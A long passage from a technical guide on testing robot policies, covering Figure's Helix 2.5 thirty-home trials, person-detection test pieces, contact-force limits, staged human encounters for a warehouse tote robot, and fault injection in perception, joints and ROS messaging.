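In September 2026, Figure, a company that makes humanoid robots, published a test that used many sites. Its chief executive, Brett Adcock (2026), announced that the company had rented 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area and was doing tasks there "without any new training". Figure's report, *Helix 2.5: Zero-Shot 30-Home Generalization*, compares two versions of a model. One first trained on Index, Figure's large collection of recorded human behaviour, and the other did not. Both then learned the same household tasks from the same data, which Figure had collected elsewhere. Park (2026), in *Helix 2.5, 처음 보는 30개 집에서 집안일을 수행한 휴머노이드 모델*, a Korean summary of the report, reproduces the results:

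| Task | Without Index | With Index |
|---|---|---|
| Fold four towels and put them in a basket | 12 of 140 (9%) | 87 of 140 (62%) |
| Put 13 to 15 scattered toys in a basket | 7 of 140 (5%) | 56 of 140 (40%) |
| Make a bed | 16 of 140 (11%) | 94 of 140 (67%) |
| All three | 35 of 420 (8%) | 237 of 420 (56%) |

Figure's text gives the overall rate without Index as 9%, but its own counts come to 8.3%. The slip makes the improvement look slightly smaller than it was.

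The report discloses a good deal about how Figure ran the test. The robot had to finish the whole task, with no partial credit, within one minute per toy or three minutes per towel. If a person had to step in for safety, the trial ended and counted as a failure. Figure used one fixed snapshot of the model for each task and did not use results from the test homes to choose it. The scoring was also blind, according to *Figure 让机器人第一次空手进陌生人家* (2026), an article in the Chinese technology publication 爱范儿.

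The robot may handle toys more reliably than towels, even though it finished the toy task less often under the whole-task rule. If each toy were an independent attempt, finishing 40% of trials with 14 toys would require a success rate of about 94% per toy. The same calculation gives about 89% per towel.

"Zero-shot" in the report's title means that the homes and objects were new to the robot, but not the tasks. Figure trained a separate policy for each task from the same base model. The comparison is strong evidence that Index helps in unfamiliar homes. Chance could not plausibly explain a gap between 8% and 56%, even if outcomes within a home were so alike that the 420 trials were worth only about 86 independent ones. The comparison is weaker evidence of how the robot would do in a particular buyer's home, because the published totals combine all 30 homes. The robot might have done about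 equally well in each, or nearly always succeeded in some and nearly always failed in others. The homes also did not all have the same number of trials of each task, since 140 trials cannot be divided evenly among 30 homes.

Figure also released about four hours of video. 智东西's *Figure新模型来了，零样本走进30个陌生家庭干家务，验证人机转换Scaling Law* (2026) describes a clip in which a person hands the robot the basket, and a buyer should ask whether the scored trials allowed that. In another clip, the robot takes more than five minutes to fold four towels. At that pace, the 87 successful towel trials alone would fill over seven hours, so the video can show only some of the trials.

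Some of Figure's peers say that its model does not generalise at all, according to the headline of 极客公园's *Figure AI 宣称找到了机器人版 scaling law，同行却说它其实根本不会泛化* (2026). The results count against this claim, because the robot finished most of its trials in homes where it had no training data. But Figure chose and rented all 30 homes in one region, so they are not a random sample of the homes where people might use the robot. Figure also reports that Helix 2.5 matched the success rate of its predecessor, Helix 02. That comparison is much less informative than the one between the two versions of Helix 2.5, because Helix 02 was tested at only one site, which had also supplied training data.

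### Conditions that developers have not seen

A new site is a fair test only if the developers could not prepare for it. They may prepare without meaning to cheat, for instance by collecting extra demonstrations with a tote that the robot failed to handle last week. Yang and colleagues criticise popular benchmarks such as LIBERO for training and testing policies in nearly identical surroundings, which makes high scores easy to reach.

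Figure set aside toys, towels and bedding for its test. An AI model then searched the task training data for the same objects, and people reviewed the results. The tote maker could do the same with totes, labels and shelf layouts. Somebody outside the development team should choose them, keep the list, and check that nobody has recorded training data in the test warehouses.

A held-back condition loses much of its value once developers learn how the robot did on it, because they will work on whatever failed. The tester should therefore prepare several sets of conditions and use a new one for each major release. The developers can then use the old sets for training and for checking that later releases have not become worse.

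### At the edge of the operating conditions

The team should test each limit in the tote robot's claim separately and then all of them together, with a 15 kg tote on a shelf 1.8 metres high in an aisle 1.8 metres wide. The claim covers that combination, but random sampling might never produce it.

The team should also test slightly beyond the claimed limits, for example with a 16 kg tote, an aisle 1.7 metres wide or a damp patch on the floor. If 1% of a customer's totes are overweight, the robot will meet about three of them every shift, even though the claim excludes them. The best response to such a tote may be to leave it on the shelf and report it, so the team should record whether the robot delivered the tote safely, declined it or did something dangerous. These trials should not count towards the 99% figure.

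A robot's performance can fall steeply after a small change in conditions. In Yang and colleagues' test, π0.5 succeeded 95% of the time when objects were up to 20 cm from their usual position, but 62.5% when they were up to 30 cm away. A test that stopped at 20 cm would have missed the drop. If the tote robot is reliable at 15 kg but often drops totes at 16 kg, the maker should lower the limit in its claim to perhaps 13 kg, because warehouse staff will not weigh every tote before shelving it.

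## Varying what people do around the robot

The people who overload totes will also step in front of the robot, reach past its arm and take away a tote it was about to grip. Because people watch the robot and react to it, testers cannot hold their behaviour constant the way they can keep a lamp at 100 lux. Memmesheimer, Overbeck and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Robots for Everyday Environments*, tested a litter-collecting robot in a Munich park and a sweeping robot in a pedestrian underpass in Ulm. Most passers-by in the park kept their distance. In the underpass, many people avoided getting close, partly because of the marked area around the robot, so members of the test panel approached it themselves to find its limits. If nobody is hurt in such a test, that may be due more to the pedestrians' caution than to the robot.

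People's behaviour also changes as they get used to a robot. A new employee may stop and wait for it to pass, but after a month of seeing it brake, may cut in front of it without looking. The team therefore needs to test with both newcomers and staff who are used to the robot. The team cannot put anyone in real danger, so people cannot take part in the encounters that matter most for safety.

### Behaviours to stage

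| Behaviour | How to stage it in the aisle | What the robot should do |
|---|---|---|
| Crossing suddenly | A rail pulls a dummy out from behind a full shelf at walking speed | Stop, or lose as much speed as it can, without dropping its tote |
| Standing in the path | An actor reads a label with their back to the robot | Wait, then go round or fetch another tote |
| Crouching or lying | A jointed dummy squats at a low shelf or lies on the floor | Stop short of the nearest part of the body |
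| Reaching into the work area | An artificial arm enters between gripper and shelf | Stop the arm before it presses too hard |
| Moving the object mid-task | An actor turns or removes the tote as the gripper approaches | Look again, then grip the tote or report it missing |
| Vague or contradictory instructions | A worker cancels a request and resends it with a different shelf number | Hold its position until the request is clear |
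| Deliberate obstruction | An actor blocks the aisle or hangs a jacket over the scanner | Stay stopped and call for help |

Instructions matter more for a robot that takes them directly from people. In Yang and colleagues' simulated tasks, vaguer wording nearly halved π0.5's success rate. Memmesheimer and colleagues tested a talking robot in a public library, where background noise and an unstable network sometimes made it misunderstand visitors. A robot that takes spoken requests therefore needs testing in a working warehouse with the conveyor running.

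If the warehouse employs people who use wheelchairs, the tests have to include them. A wheelchair's footrests stick out in front of its wheels, and its user cannot step sideways in an aisle 1.8 metres wide, so the robot may have to back out. The team can start with a dummy in a wheelchair, but only people who use wheelchairs every day can show how they would get past the robot.

The tests should include children only if the robot's operating conditions allow for their presence. ISO 3691-4, *Industrial trucks* (2023), the international safety standard for driverless industrial trucks, does not cover the extra hazards of trucks intended for public zones, which it defines as spaces open to people without specific training. A maker that moves the tote robot from a warehouse to a shop open to the public therefore needs new tests.

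### Cylinders that stand for people

ISO 3691-4 covers wheeled warehouse robots. According to Memmesheimer and colleagues, its tests for detecting people use two cylinders, one for a person lying down and one for a person standing. Both reflect only 2% to 6% of light, because dark surfaces are hard for a laser scanner to detect. ASTM's *Standard Guide for Set of Objects used with A-UGVs* (2022) gives the sizes of a similar pair in the American standard. A cylinder 20 cm across and 60 cm long represents a torso on the floor, and one 7 cm across and 40 cm high represents a standing leg. The tester places a cylinder in the robot's path and checks that the robot stops before its rigid parts touch it.

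The requirement in the 2020 edition, quoted in *A Digital Twin Approach for Adaptive Compliance in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2023), has a large gap because it makes a truck stop for a stationary person but not for someone who steps into its path. The edition also lets a truck switch between detection zones according to its speed, direction or load, so the tote team should repeat the test in every zone. A draft revision of the standard, DIN's *Industrial trucks* (2026), has separate test set-ups for trucks travelling straight, on a curve and turning on the spot, and for detection at the side.

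ASTM (2017) published a test that measures how much kinetic energy a vehicle loses when an object appears too close for the vehicle to stop in time. Suppose the tote robot travels at 1.2 metres a second, takes 0.3 seconds to react and then brakes at 1 metre per second squared. It needs about 1.1 metres to stop. If someone steps out 0.8 metres ahead and stands still, the robot will hit them at 0.75 metres a second, with 39% of its kinetic energy left. Slowing to 1 metre a second before each shelf end would let it stop just in time. The ASTM test does not measure whether the load stays stable, so the tote team also has to record whether the hard stop throws the tote off.

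Passing with either cylinder is weak evidence that the robot will stop for a person crouching in dark clothing. The main gap is the shape, since the cylinders are nearly as dark as the black corduroy trousers imitated in another standard (1.8%). If the tote robot's scanner sweeps a flat plane 15 cm above the floor, it can measure the distance to a crouching worker's shins, but the worker's head may be 40 cm nearer. A robot that stops 30 cm from the shins would already have hit the head.

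Cylinders are even less informative about a camera system that recognises people by their shape. *Principles for the testing of Person Detection Systems for Mobile Machinery* (2026), from the German certification body DGUV Test, also uses a cylinder, 40 to 50 cm across and up to a metre high. The system fails if it ever reports the cylinder as a person, so behaviour that is correct in this test would fail the truck test. Neither test shows whether a neural network will recognise somebody curled up against a dark shelf.

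Bostelman, Hong and Eastman report that the committee behind the American standard considered adding a human-shaped test piece. ASTM's 2022 guide still lists only the two cylinders and a flat plate. Memmesheimer and colleagues made their own pieces for the park, because industrial test pieces are based on healthy working adults who know the risks. They used a cylinder 50 cm high and 30 cm across, covered in dark cloth or denim, to represent a squatting five-year-old. The robot's camera detected the pieces in most runs, but the only safety-rated part was the bumper, which reacts after contact.

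Feet near the wheels need a separate check. *Near-Field Perception for Safety Enhancement of Autonomous Mobile Robots in Manufacturing Environments* (2025) describes a system that projects a line of light onto the floor about 50 cm from the robot and looks for breaks in it. In laboratory trials with shoes, tools and other objects, the system missed fewer than 5% of them. It could be useful as an extra warning, but the tote robot's safety function must fail no more than once in 10,000 events.

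### From dummies to ordinary staff

It is safest to introduce people last. ARRNet's *HRI* (2025), a test procedure for farm robots, requires the robot's detection software to pass an off-line test before real people take part. The robot then stands still while testers present a standing dummy, a dummy on a trolley, and adults in light, dark and high-visibility clothing, some carrying boxes or partly hidden. An observer records whether the robot signals each detection. Testers check stopping and collision avoidance only after that.

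Dummies can take blows and repeat a movement hundreds of times, so they suit tests of sudden crossings and other situations that could injure someone. They can't show whether a person would have jumped out of the way or frozen. A dummy may also lack cues that a sensor uses, such as body heat or the swing of a walking leg.

Trained actors add real bodies and clothes to the tests. DGUV Test's rules require a test person to stand or kneel in at least 20 positions, with and without a helmet and high-visibility vest. In at least ten further positions, a cover hides about a third of the body. The machine stays still, and the system must detect the person every time. About 86 tests use a fully visible person. Even if these tests were independent, 86 successes would support a detection rate of only 96.6%. The test person must be between 1.50 and 1.90 metres tall, but the rules do not require more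 than one test person, so the results might depend on one person's build.

An actor with a script also knows what the robot is about to do, so the team needs ordinary participants to find out whether people misread it, for example by taking a pause as an invitation to walk past. They should take part only in kinds of encounter the robot has already handled safely with dummies at full speed. An assistant should hold a stop button that works independently of the policy, and the robot should have no exposed edges. Running the robot more slowly reduces the danger, but people may react differently to a slow robot, so the results would apply only at that speed.

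Participants have to know that the robot will move near them and that they can leave at any time. The team may keep the timing of an event secret, but it must tell participants that the robot could touch them. Warehouse staff may find it hard to refuse their manager, so somebody else should recruit them. An ethics committee should review the plan. For children, the team also needs a parent's consent and the child's own agreement. The team should use test pieces, not children, to find out whether the robot can hurt a child.

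Observing the robot in ordinary use can reveal behaviour that nobody thought to stage and show how often each kind occurs. But dangerous encounters will be rare, and observers cannot repeat them. The test itself can also affect what people do. In the library, few visitors came during the test, which seemed to make those who tried the robot more self-conscious.

### Measuring the force of contact

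The tote robot's arm works close to shelves where people put their hands, so some contact is likely. As ANSI's *ISO 10218-1:2025* explains, the 2025 edition of the robot-arm standard took in the contents of ISO/TS 15066, an earlier specification for robots that work beside people. The limits depend on the part of the body. Rustler, Misar and Hoffmann (2024), in *Adaptive Collision Sensitivity for Efficient and Safe Human-Robot Collaboration*, give those for the back of the hand as 140 newtons if the robot traps it and 280 newtons if the hand can recoil. They estimate the force from

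force = speed × √stiffness / √(1/robot mass + 1/body-part mass)

With a stiffness of 75,000 newtons per metre, an effective robot mass of 15 kg and a human arm of 5.6 kg, the force reaches 280 newtons at about 0.5 metres a second. A trapped hand cannot recoil, so the last term drops out, and the force reaches 140 newtons at only 0.13 metres a second. The tote robot's arm would therefore have to move very slowly wherever it could pin a hand against a shelf.

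Testers check the estimate by driving the robot into a measuring device. *Effect of Active and Passive Protective Soft Skins on Collision Forces* (2022) describes one that records forces from 20 to 500 newtons, 1,000 times a second, through a pad that imitates the chosen body part. To imitate a trapped hand, testers fix the device in place. To imitate a hand that can recoil, the researchers mounted it on a sliding carriage, with a total moving mass of 5.3 kg.

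Pressure has to be measured separately from force, often with a film that changes colour where something presses on it. An early draft of ISO/TS 15066, reproduced in *Automated Guided Vehicle Bumper Test Method Development* (Norcross, Bostelman and Falco, 2015), limited clamping force on a hand to 135 newtons and pressure to 60 newtons per square centimetre. The corner of a tote pressing with 100 newtons on one square centimetre would have met the force limit but exceeded the pressure limit.

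The type of contact can also be unclear. *ISO/TS 15066* (2022), a paper on how people interpret the specification, shows that a contact can be classed as either trapping or brief if the arm traps a hand but pulls back within half a second. For the back of the hand, the permitted force is twice as high for brief contact as for trapping. The tote team should use the lower limit wherever the robot could trap someone.

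A robot whose average impact force is below the limit may still be unsafe, because individual impacts can exceed it. Rustler and colleagues drove an arm into a fixed device 60 times at 0.4 metres a second. The force, corrected for foam padding, averaged 117 newtons, with a spread of 53. If the readings followed a normal distribution, about a third of the impacts exceeded the 140-newton limit. They call their software's estimate of 175 newtons conservative because it is above the average, but under the same assumption about one impact in seven would have exceeded that too. They present the experiment as a demonstration of feasibility, not a complete safety validation. The tote team should report the hardest impact as well as the average.

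The direction of impact also matters. Norcross and colleagues tested a plastic bumper whose switch responded well to impacts from the front, but when they pushed it from the side, within 10 cm of the vehicle, the switch did not trigger within the load limits of their rig. The robot's operating mode matters too. The park robot drove itself at 0.3 metres a second, but under remote control it moved faster and exceeded the acceptable impact force. If remote operators can drive the tote robot, the team has to repeat the contact tests in that mode.

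### Distance, delay and discomfort

A robot that never touches anyone can still be unpleasant to work beside. *Principles and Guidelines for Evaluating Social Robot Navigation Algorithms* (2023) lists eight principles for robots that move among people. Besides safety, they include comfort, politeness and legibility (people can tell what the robot is about to do).

Distance is the easiest of these qualities to measure. The tote team already scores each encounter by how far the robot stays outside its half-metre limit. But a gap of 0.6 metres might mean the robot stopped in good time or the worker jumped back. The park robot sometimes turned so sharply that people had to move quickly out of its way. The team should therefore record who gave way and the time to collision, which is the gap divided by the closing speed. A worker and robot one metre apart, approaching at a combined 2.4 metres a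 second, would collide in about 0.4 seconds.

To measure delay, Memmesheimer and colleagues planned to use video of the underpass to compare how long people took to cross a stretch with and without the robot, and to time each conflict over who goes first. If the tote robot delays a worker by four seconds in each of 200 encounters a shift, the staff lose about 13 minutes. Robots lose time too. In one run in the park, the litter robot missed 7 of the 23 pieces of litter that the testers had put down, mostly because it steered around people.

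To measure discomfort, the testers have to ask people. In the park and the underpass, only members of the expert panel filled in the questionnaires, so the ratings don't show how passers-by felt. The panel noticed that lights, icons, projections and speech together could overwhelm people in a narrow underpass. The tote team should ask participants about discomfort straight after each encounter. It should also note whether they stopped, sped up or took another aisle, because somebody who has worked beside the robot for a month may report no discomfort but still avoid its aisle.

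### A test matrix for the warehouse aisle

The figures below are numbers of encounters. The team would use 12 trained actors and 30 ordinary participants.

| Behaviour | Dummy or test rig | Actors | Participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walking past or meeting head-on | 60 | 48 | 60 |
| Standing in the path | 60 | 48 | 60 |
| Stepping out from behind a shelf | 300 | – | – |
| Crouching, kneeling or lying | 300 | 48, with wheels locked | – |
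| Reaching towards the gripper | 300 | – | – |
| Moving the tote mid-task | – | 48 | 60 |
| Changing or contradicting a request | – | 48 | 60 |
| Deliberate obstruction | – | 48 | – |

At five minutes each, the 1,548 encounters would take about 16 shifts. The 300 crouching trials could combine five postures, four sets of clothing, three tote positions and five directions of travel. If the robot stops correctly in all 300, the result supports a 99% success rate for that mix of conditions. These trials are for finding blind spots and do not replace the safety function's 30,000 stops on a rig.

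The number of participants matters as much as the number of encounters, because each person tends to behave similarly each time. With an intra-cluster correlation of 0.1, 240 encounters provide about as much information as 141 independent ones if they are spread across 30 people, but only 27 if they are spread across three. If none of the 30 has an unsafe encounter, the team can claim with 95% confidence that at least 90% of similar people would complete the same set of encounters safely. Half of the participants should be new to the robot, and the group should vary in height, age and walking speed.

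The robot can surprise each newcomer only once, so the team should vary which of the four behaviours newcomers see first. With 15 newcomers, that gives about four first encounters for each behaviour. The team should also invite the same people back after they have worked beside the robot for a month, to see whether they now pass closer to it or no longer look at it.

During the 320-hour run, the team should review video of every encounter closer than half a metre and a random sample of the rest. If workers have started resting boxes on the robot's base while it waits, the team should add that behaviour to the matrix as a new row and use a dummy in the first trials.

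## Injecting faults

*Fault injection* means causing a known fault at a known moment to find out whether the robot detects it, limits the damage, and then either carries on or stops safely. For example, testers can disable the tote robot's scanner by hanging a jacket over it, as a worker might do unintentionally. Waiting for faults to occur naturally takes too long. If the gripper camera freezes once in 500 hours on average, there is a 53% chance that it will not freeze during the 320-hour run.

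### Choosing the faults

The team can start with a failure analysis, which lists the ways each part of the robot can fail and what the other parts would then receive. A loose cable, a crashed camera driver and an overloaded processor may all leave the policy with the same frozen image, so one injected fault can stand for several causes.

Field records help the team decide which faults need the most trials. The tote robot's own intervention logs are the best source, and Carlson's studies of older field robots point to control systems, grippers and wheels. The team should also look at accident records, because the most common faults may not be the ones that hurt people. *Blackout vs. Freeze* (Suh, Han and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of 303 human–robot incidents in which unexpected activation accounted for over 60% of cases. The team should therefore test what the arm does when power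 returns after a cut, since a worker may be reaching into the shelf by then.

| Where to inject | Faults | How to cause them |
|---|---|---|
| Sensing | Frozen, delayed or noisy images; a blocked scanner | Alter the data before it reaches the policy, or cover the sensor |
| Computing | Lost messages; a crashed program | Drop the messages, or kill the program |
| Planning | A garbled plan; a request for a missing tote | Edit the plan or the request |
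| Actuation | A slipping grip; a locked or stiff joint | Reduce the grip force, or hold one joint still |
| Power | A voltage dip; a sudden cut | Use a programmable power supply, or open the main switch |
| Network | A slow or broken link to the warehouse system | Delay or block traffic at the wireless access point |

### Type, onset, duration and intensity

Other testers can repeat a fault only if they know its type, when it begins, how long it lasts and how strong it is. Three faults for the tote robot might be:

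| Type | Onset | Duration | Intensity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen gripper camera | Gripper 10 cm from the tote | 0.5, 1 or 4 seconds | Whole image frozen; other cameras working |
| Slipping grip | Tote 5 cm above the shelf | Until the robot puts the tote down | Grip force cut by 25%, 50% or 75% |
| Lost scanner messages | Robot 3 metres from a dummy | 1 second | 10%, 50% or all of the messages |

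This gives nine settings. By the zero-failure rule, 29 acceptable responses in 29 trials would support a rate of only 90% for one setting, and running each of the nine settings 29 times takes 261 trials. The team can also run each trial without the fault, from the same starting arrangement. *Learning to Act under Visual Interruptions with Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) pairs its simulated runs this way and scores the interrupted run only if the fault-free run succeeded, which avoids attributing to the fault a failure that would have happened anyway.

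Suh and colleagues' experiments show how much these settings matter. They simulated an arm with one camera on its wrist and another viewing the whole scene, then blacked out or froze one of the two images. A wrist image that was black from the start cut π0.5's success rate from 95.3% to 21.3%, and a frozen one cut it to zero. With the frozen image, the robot pushed other objects aside in 42.7% of trials, compared with 5.3% with the black image. It also pressed on something with more than 100 newtons for about a quarter of a second in 36% of trials, which never happened with the black image. When the fault began after the gripper had closed, the success rate was 77.3% with the black image and 69.3% with the frozen one.

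The length of a freeze matters because a frozen image is accurate at first. For the first second after the wrist camera froze, the robot's commands were almost the same as with a working camera. Between about 2.5 and 4 seconds, they were typically unrelated to the normal ones. A team that tested only half-second freezes could easily conclude that freezing is harmless.

On a real arm, with ten trials per condition, π0.5 succeeded every time with working cameras and never with either wrist-camera fault. When the scene camera's image was black, it succeeded nine times, but in two of those nine the robot touched something it shouldn't have.

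### Alpha

When a robot fails under a fault, the fault may have made success impossible or the robot may have responded badly. Joy (2026), in *Alpha*, tried to separate the two by testing two planners under the same faults. In a simulator, an arm had to pick up a block and put it down in a marked zone. The language model Llama-3 planned 75 runs, and a script that knew the block's exact position planned another 75. Both sets used the same starting positions and random draws.

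Joy injected four classes of fault. *Sensor lag* gave the planner an old position for the block. *Grip slip* weakened or released the grip as the arm lifted. *Unreachable targets* shifted the arm's commanded positions outwards, beyond its reach. *Planner-output corruption* deleted parts of the written plan or broke its syntax. Each class had three intensities, with five runs per planner at each intensity.

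| Condition | Runs per planner | Successes, script | Successes, Llama-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fault | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Sensor lag | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| Grip slip | 15 | 6 | 6 |
| Unreachable targets | 15 | 0 | 0 |
| Planner-output corruption | 15 | 15 | 0 |
| Lag and slip together | 5 | 2 | 2 |

Apart from the corrupted plans, each planner succeeded in 33 of 60 runs (55%), and both succeeded in the same 33. Joy concludes that the faults affected both planners equally. Without the scripted planner for comparison, a reader might have blamed Llama-3 for every dropped block.

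That agreement does not show whether a language model would have responded to a slip worse than a script, because neither planner had a chance to respond. Both planners wrote a plan at the start, the same controller carried out both plans, and the same random draw decided whether the block slipped.

The 55% also depends on Joy's mix of conditions. Without the ten fault-free runs, it would be 46% (23 of 50). As with lighting or clutter, a fault's effect in service depends on how often it occurs. If the tote robot's camera freezes once in 50 hours and the robot needs help after 60% of the freezes, then freezes cause one intervention per 83 hours.

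The planners' results differed only when Joy corrupted the plan. Llama-3's plan was text, and a checking program rejected the damaged version, so the arm never moved, which is a safe stop but not a success. The script passed its plan on without turning it into text, so it bypassed the corrupted interface, and its 15 successes were in effect fault-free runs. Joy acknowledges that this part of the experiment tests the interface and not the quality of the planning. A fairer comparison would have sent the script's plan through the same interface.

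With only five runs per setting, three successes are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from 23% to 88%. In the unreachable-target runs, nothing in the simulation varied between the five repeats of a setting, so all five ended with the same placement error and provide no more information than one run. Joy's collision monitor also ignored forces below 3,000 newtons, 15 times the limit that Fan and colleagues used, so the lack of recorded collisions under the other faults is little reassurance.

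### Checking that the fault was delivered

Joy's three lag settings requested delays of 0.56, 1.02 and 1.5 seconds. But the simulation had been running for only half a second when the planner read the scene data, so no older data existed and all three settings delivered a delay of 0.5 seconds. The block had dropped 2.5 cm onto the table in that time, and the gripper, which opens to 8 cm, could still grasp it. Joy compared the requested and delivered delays and reported the difference. Without that check, the 15 successes per planner would have suggested that a delay of 1.5 seconds is harmless.

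A shorter delay can do great harm when the robot uses its camera throughout the task. In *Homeward*, a 2026 paper on robots whose cameras have moved, the success rates of simulated policies fell by 15 to 48 percentage points when they acted on images and joint readings a quarter of a second old. *LIBERO-VPro* (2026) delayed one of two simulated cameras, froze it or made it replay old images, and six models that normally succeeded more than 90% of the time averaged between 17% and 35%. On a real arm, delaying one camera by one planning cycle cut π0.5's successes at picking up and placing an object from ten out of ten to two. The same delay had no effect on moving a box across the table. A team therefore cannot assume that a delay tolerable in one task will be tolerable in another.

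The intensity of Joy's other faults is also in doubt. The paper gives slip probabilities of 27%, 52.5% and 86.5%, but its formula produces 38%, 66% and 95%. The block slipped in two, three and four of the five lifts at these settings, which fits either set of probabilities. At the lowest corruption setting, the formula gives a 46% chance of corrupting each plan, yet all five of Llama-3's runs failed. If the 46% were right and only corrupted plans failed, all five runs would fail about one time in fifty.

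The tote team should record what the policy received as well as the instructions the team gave the injection software. It can check for a frozen camera by comparing successive images and their time stamps, and for a slipping grip by measuring the force at the fingers. If a fault never occurred, the team should count the trial as fault-free, not as a good response to a fault. It should also run some trials with the injection software switched on but set to change nothing, to check whether the software itself slows the robot.

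### Locked and stiff joints

A policy can also give sensible commands that the arm carries out wrongly. Jo, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Vulnerability of Vision-Language-Action Models under Joint-Level Physical Faults*, simulated an arm with seven joints. They locked one joint at a time, confined it to 5% of its normal range, or multiplied its friction by 300. Without a fault, π0.5 succeeded 96.6% of the time. With one, its success rates over 2,000 runs per setting were:

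| Joint, counting from the base | Locked | 5% of range | 300 times the friction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57.4% | 85.5% | 60.5% |
| 2 | 0% | 0% | 34.0% |
| 3 | 37.5% | 81.6% | 44.0% |
| 4 | 5.1% | 11.8% | 5.9% |
| 5 | 85.2% | 87.0% | 84.3% |
| 6 | 86.9% | 91.7% | 89.0% |
| 7 | 66.7% | 71.4% | 67.7% |

The robot would look robust in a test that locked only its sixth joint but hopeless in one that locked only its second. Locking the second joint makes many of the tasks physically impossible, so the fair test in that case is whether the robot stops safely. Under a friction fault, the arm can still reach every position it needs, but success drops because its movements no longer match the policy's commands.

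Jo and colleagues also locked a joint for a set number of steps, then released it and let the policy continue with a working arm. The longer the joint had been locked, the less often the policy completed the task. By the time they released the joint, the arm had drifted into positions unlike those in the training data. Testers should therefore keep a trial running after the fault clears. The result also suggests that the tote robot should pause as soon as a joint stops responding to commands.

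On a real arm of another type, they locked only two joints, because faults in the others made the task nearly impossible or could have damaged the hardware. π0.5 failed every trial with either joint locked. In simulation, locking the joints with the same numbers had left the success rate above 85%. The arms and tasks differed, so the results don't contradict each other, but the tote team cannot use the table of simulation results to decide which of its own joints matter.

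### Injecting faults through messages and code

Many robots use the Robot Operating System (ROS), *middleware* that carries messages between a robot's programs. One program publishes messages under a topic name, such as the name of a camera, and others subscribe to that topic. To inject a fault, testers rename the camera's topic so that its images go to an extra program, which delays, drops or alters them and publishes the result under the original name. The policy's code stays the same, so the test still applies to the version in the claim. *Using Dynamic Binary Instrumentation to Detect Failures in Robotics Software* (2022) delayed messages in this way. *ROS Help Desk* (2025) keeps the topic, type, size and frequency of each fault in a settings file so that another team can repeat the test.

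Recording the messages can itself cause a fault. *ros2probe* (2026) explains that the standard recording tools for ROS 2, the current version, subscribe to a topic like any other program and so add a second stream of data. On a nearly full network link, that stream can crowd out the messages the robot needs. The tote team should check that its fault-free trials go equally well with the recorder on and off.

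An earlier system, ASTAA, altered messages on 17 real robots, vehicles and software libraries over five years. *Robustness Testing of Autonomy Software* (Hutchison, Zizyte and colleagues, 2018) describes how ASTAA changes one field in every message of a given type, on a given channel, between two times. The new values come from a dictionary of awkward cases, such as "not a number". Because ASTAA changes live messages instead of inventing whole ones, the robot keeps the feedback that its control loops need. ASTAA also checks safety rules, such as that the robot never moves while its emergency stop is engaged. It found hundreds of bugs, including one that could make a robot's arm hit its own base and another that let a ground vehicle exceed its speed limit.

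Sensible commands can also be dangerous at the wrong moment. *Testing the Input Timing Robustness of Real-time Control Software for Autonomous Systems* describes an experiment by Powell, Arlat and colleagues at LAAS, a French research laboratory. They took a valid mission script for a simulated planetary rover and randomly deleted, added or swapped commands. They ran 293 altered scripts on three versions of the rover's low-level software, which was supposed to reject or interrupt unsafe activities. The established version lacked some of the required protections and let at least one unsafe command through in 74 runs. A preliminary replacement hung in 42 runs, and the tests revealed that its developers had accidentally left out a protection. The corrected replacement hung only once. Its developers had formally proved their model of the software correct, but a defect in the code generator produced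 code that did not match the model.

The tests also flagged safety violations in 11 runs of the corrected version, all of them wrongly. When two events happened almost together, the log could show them in the wrong order. Powell and colleagues warn that nobody would have a reason to investigate the opposite mistake, a real violation that looks correct in the log. In other work at LAAS, *Fault tolerant planning* injected faults into the models a robot's planner relied on. Giving the planner several different models greatly improved reliability in simulation.

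Symbolic fault injection checks a robot's plan without running the robot. Meywerk, Herdt and Drechsler (2022), in *Symbolic Fault Injection for Plan-based Robotics*, analysed eight hand-written plans for fetching and delivering objects. Their software assumes that any basic action, such as grasping, may fail at any time in any of its listed ways, and traces every resulting path through the plan. It found unhandled failures in all eight. The most complex plan had 59,161 paths, which took less than ten minutes to check. The method can prove that a plan handles every listed failure, but it cannot find a failure missing from the list. It also needs a plan written as code, so the tote team could apply it to the program that decides what to do after a missed grasp, but not to the neural network that does the grasping.

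### Two faults at once

Meywerk and colleagues found some unhandled failures that appeared only when an action failed while the robot was responding to another failure. For example, the tote robot might respond to a frozen camera by backing away from the shelf, which is safe only if the scanner is working. Testing the camera and scanner faults separately would not reveal this danger.

Ten faults make 45 pairs, and more if the order matters, so the team has to choose which to test. Hutchison and colleagues note that one input, or a combination of at most two, causes many software errors, which is a reason to test pairs before larger groups. Faults with a common cause should come first. If the camera and the scanner share a power supply, one voltage dip can disable both, and the policy and the safety function would then fail together. Next, the team should inject a second fault while the robot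 is responding to the first. The team should also combine a fault with no visible effect, such as a dead backup brake, with the fault that the backup is meant to cover.

Alpha combined sensor lag with grip slip, and each planner succeeded in two of five runs, the same as with slip alone at that intensity. This is weak evidence that the two faults don't interact, because each planner had only five runs and the delivered lag had never caused a failure by itself.

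### Injecting faults on a real robot

Powell and colleagues used a simulator partly because their altered scripts could have made a real rover behave dangerously. They add that simulation cannot fully replace tests on the real machine, where timing and imperfect sensors can cause problems that are hard to model.

The tote team can test each fault in stages, first in simulation, then on the real robot with its wheels off the floor and its arm empty, then at low speed with soft totes, and finally at full speed with dummies and no people within reach. The stop button must work independently of the injection software, and every injected fault should end by itself after a set time in case the software crashes. When the fault is in the safety function itself, a physical barrier has to protect the staff. Safety standards set separate requirements for how often such a function may fail.

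Software can imitate the symptom of a fault but not all of its physical effects. A joint that the software holds still does not grind or heat up like one with a broken gear. The team should therefore repeat a few faults physically by unplugging a cable, putting oil on a tote handle or fitting a worn gripper pad. The team also has to remove or lock the injection software before the robot ships, because anyone who gained access to it could freeze the robot's camera in a customer's aisle.

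### Faults that nobody imagined

Testers can inject only the faults they have thought of. Chur and colleagues acknowledge that failures are hard to anticipate because robots work in such a wide range of situations.

Random testing partly solves this problem. *Challenges in Autonomous Vehicle Testing and Validation* (Koopman and Wagner, 2016) describes testing systems with random combinations of valid and exceptional values drawn from a dictionary. It reports that this commonly finds defects that extensive field testing has missed, including missing backups in a system's design. The method works best for values that are plainly wrong. A dictionary of bad numbers would not include a camera image of the wrong shelf, because the image itself is valid.

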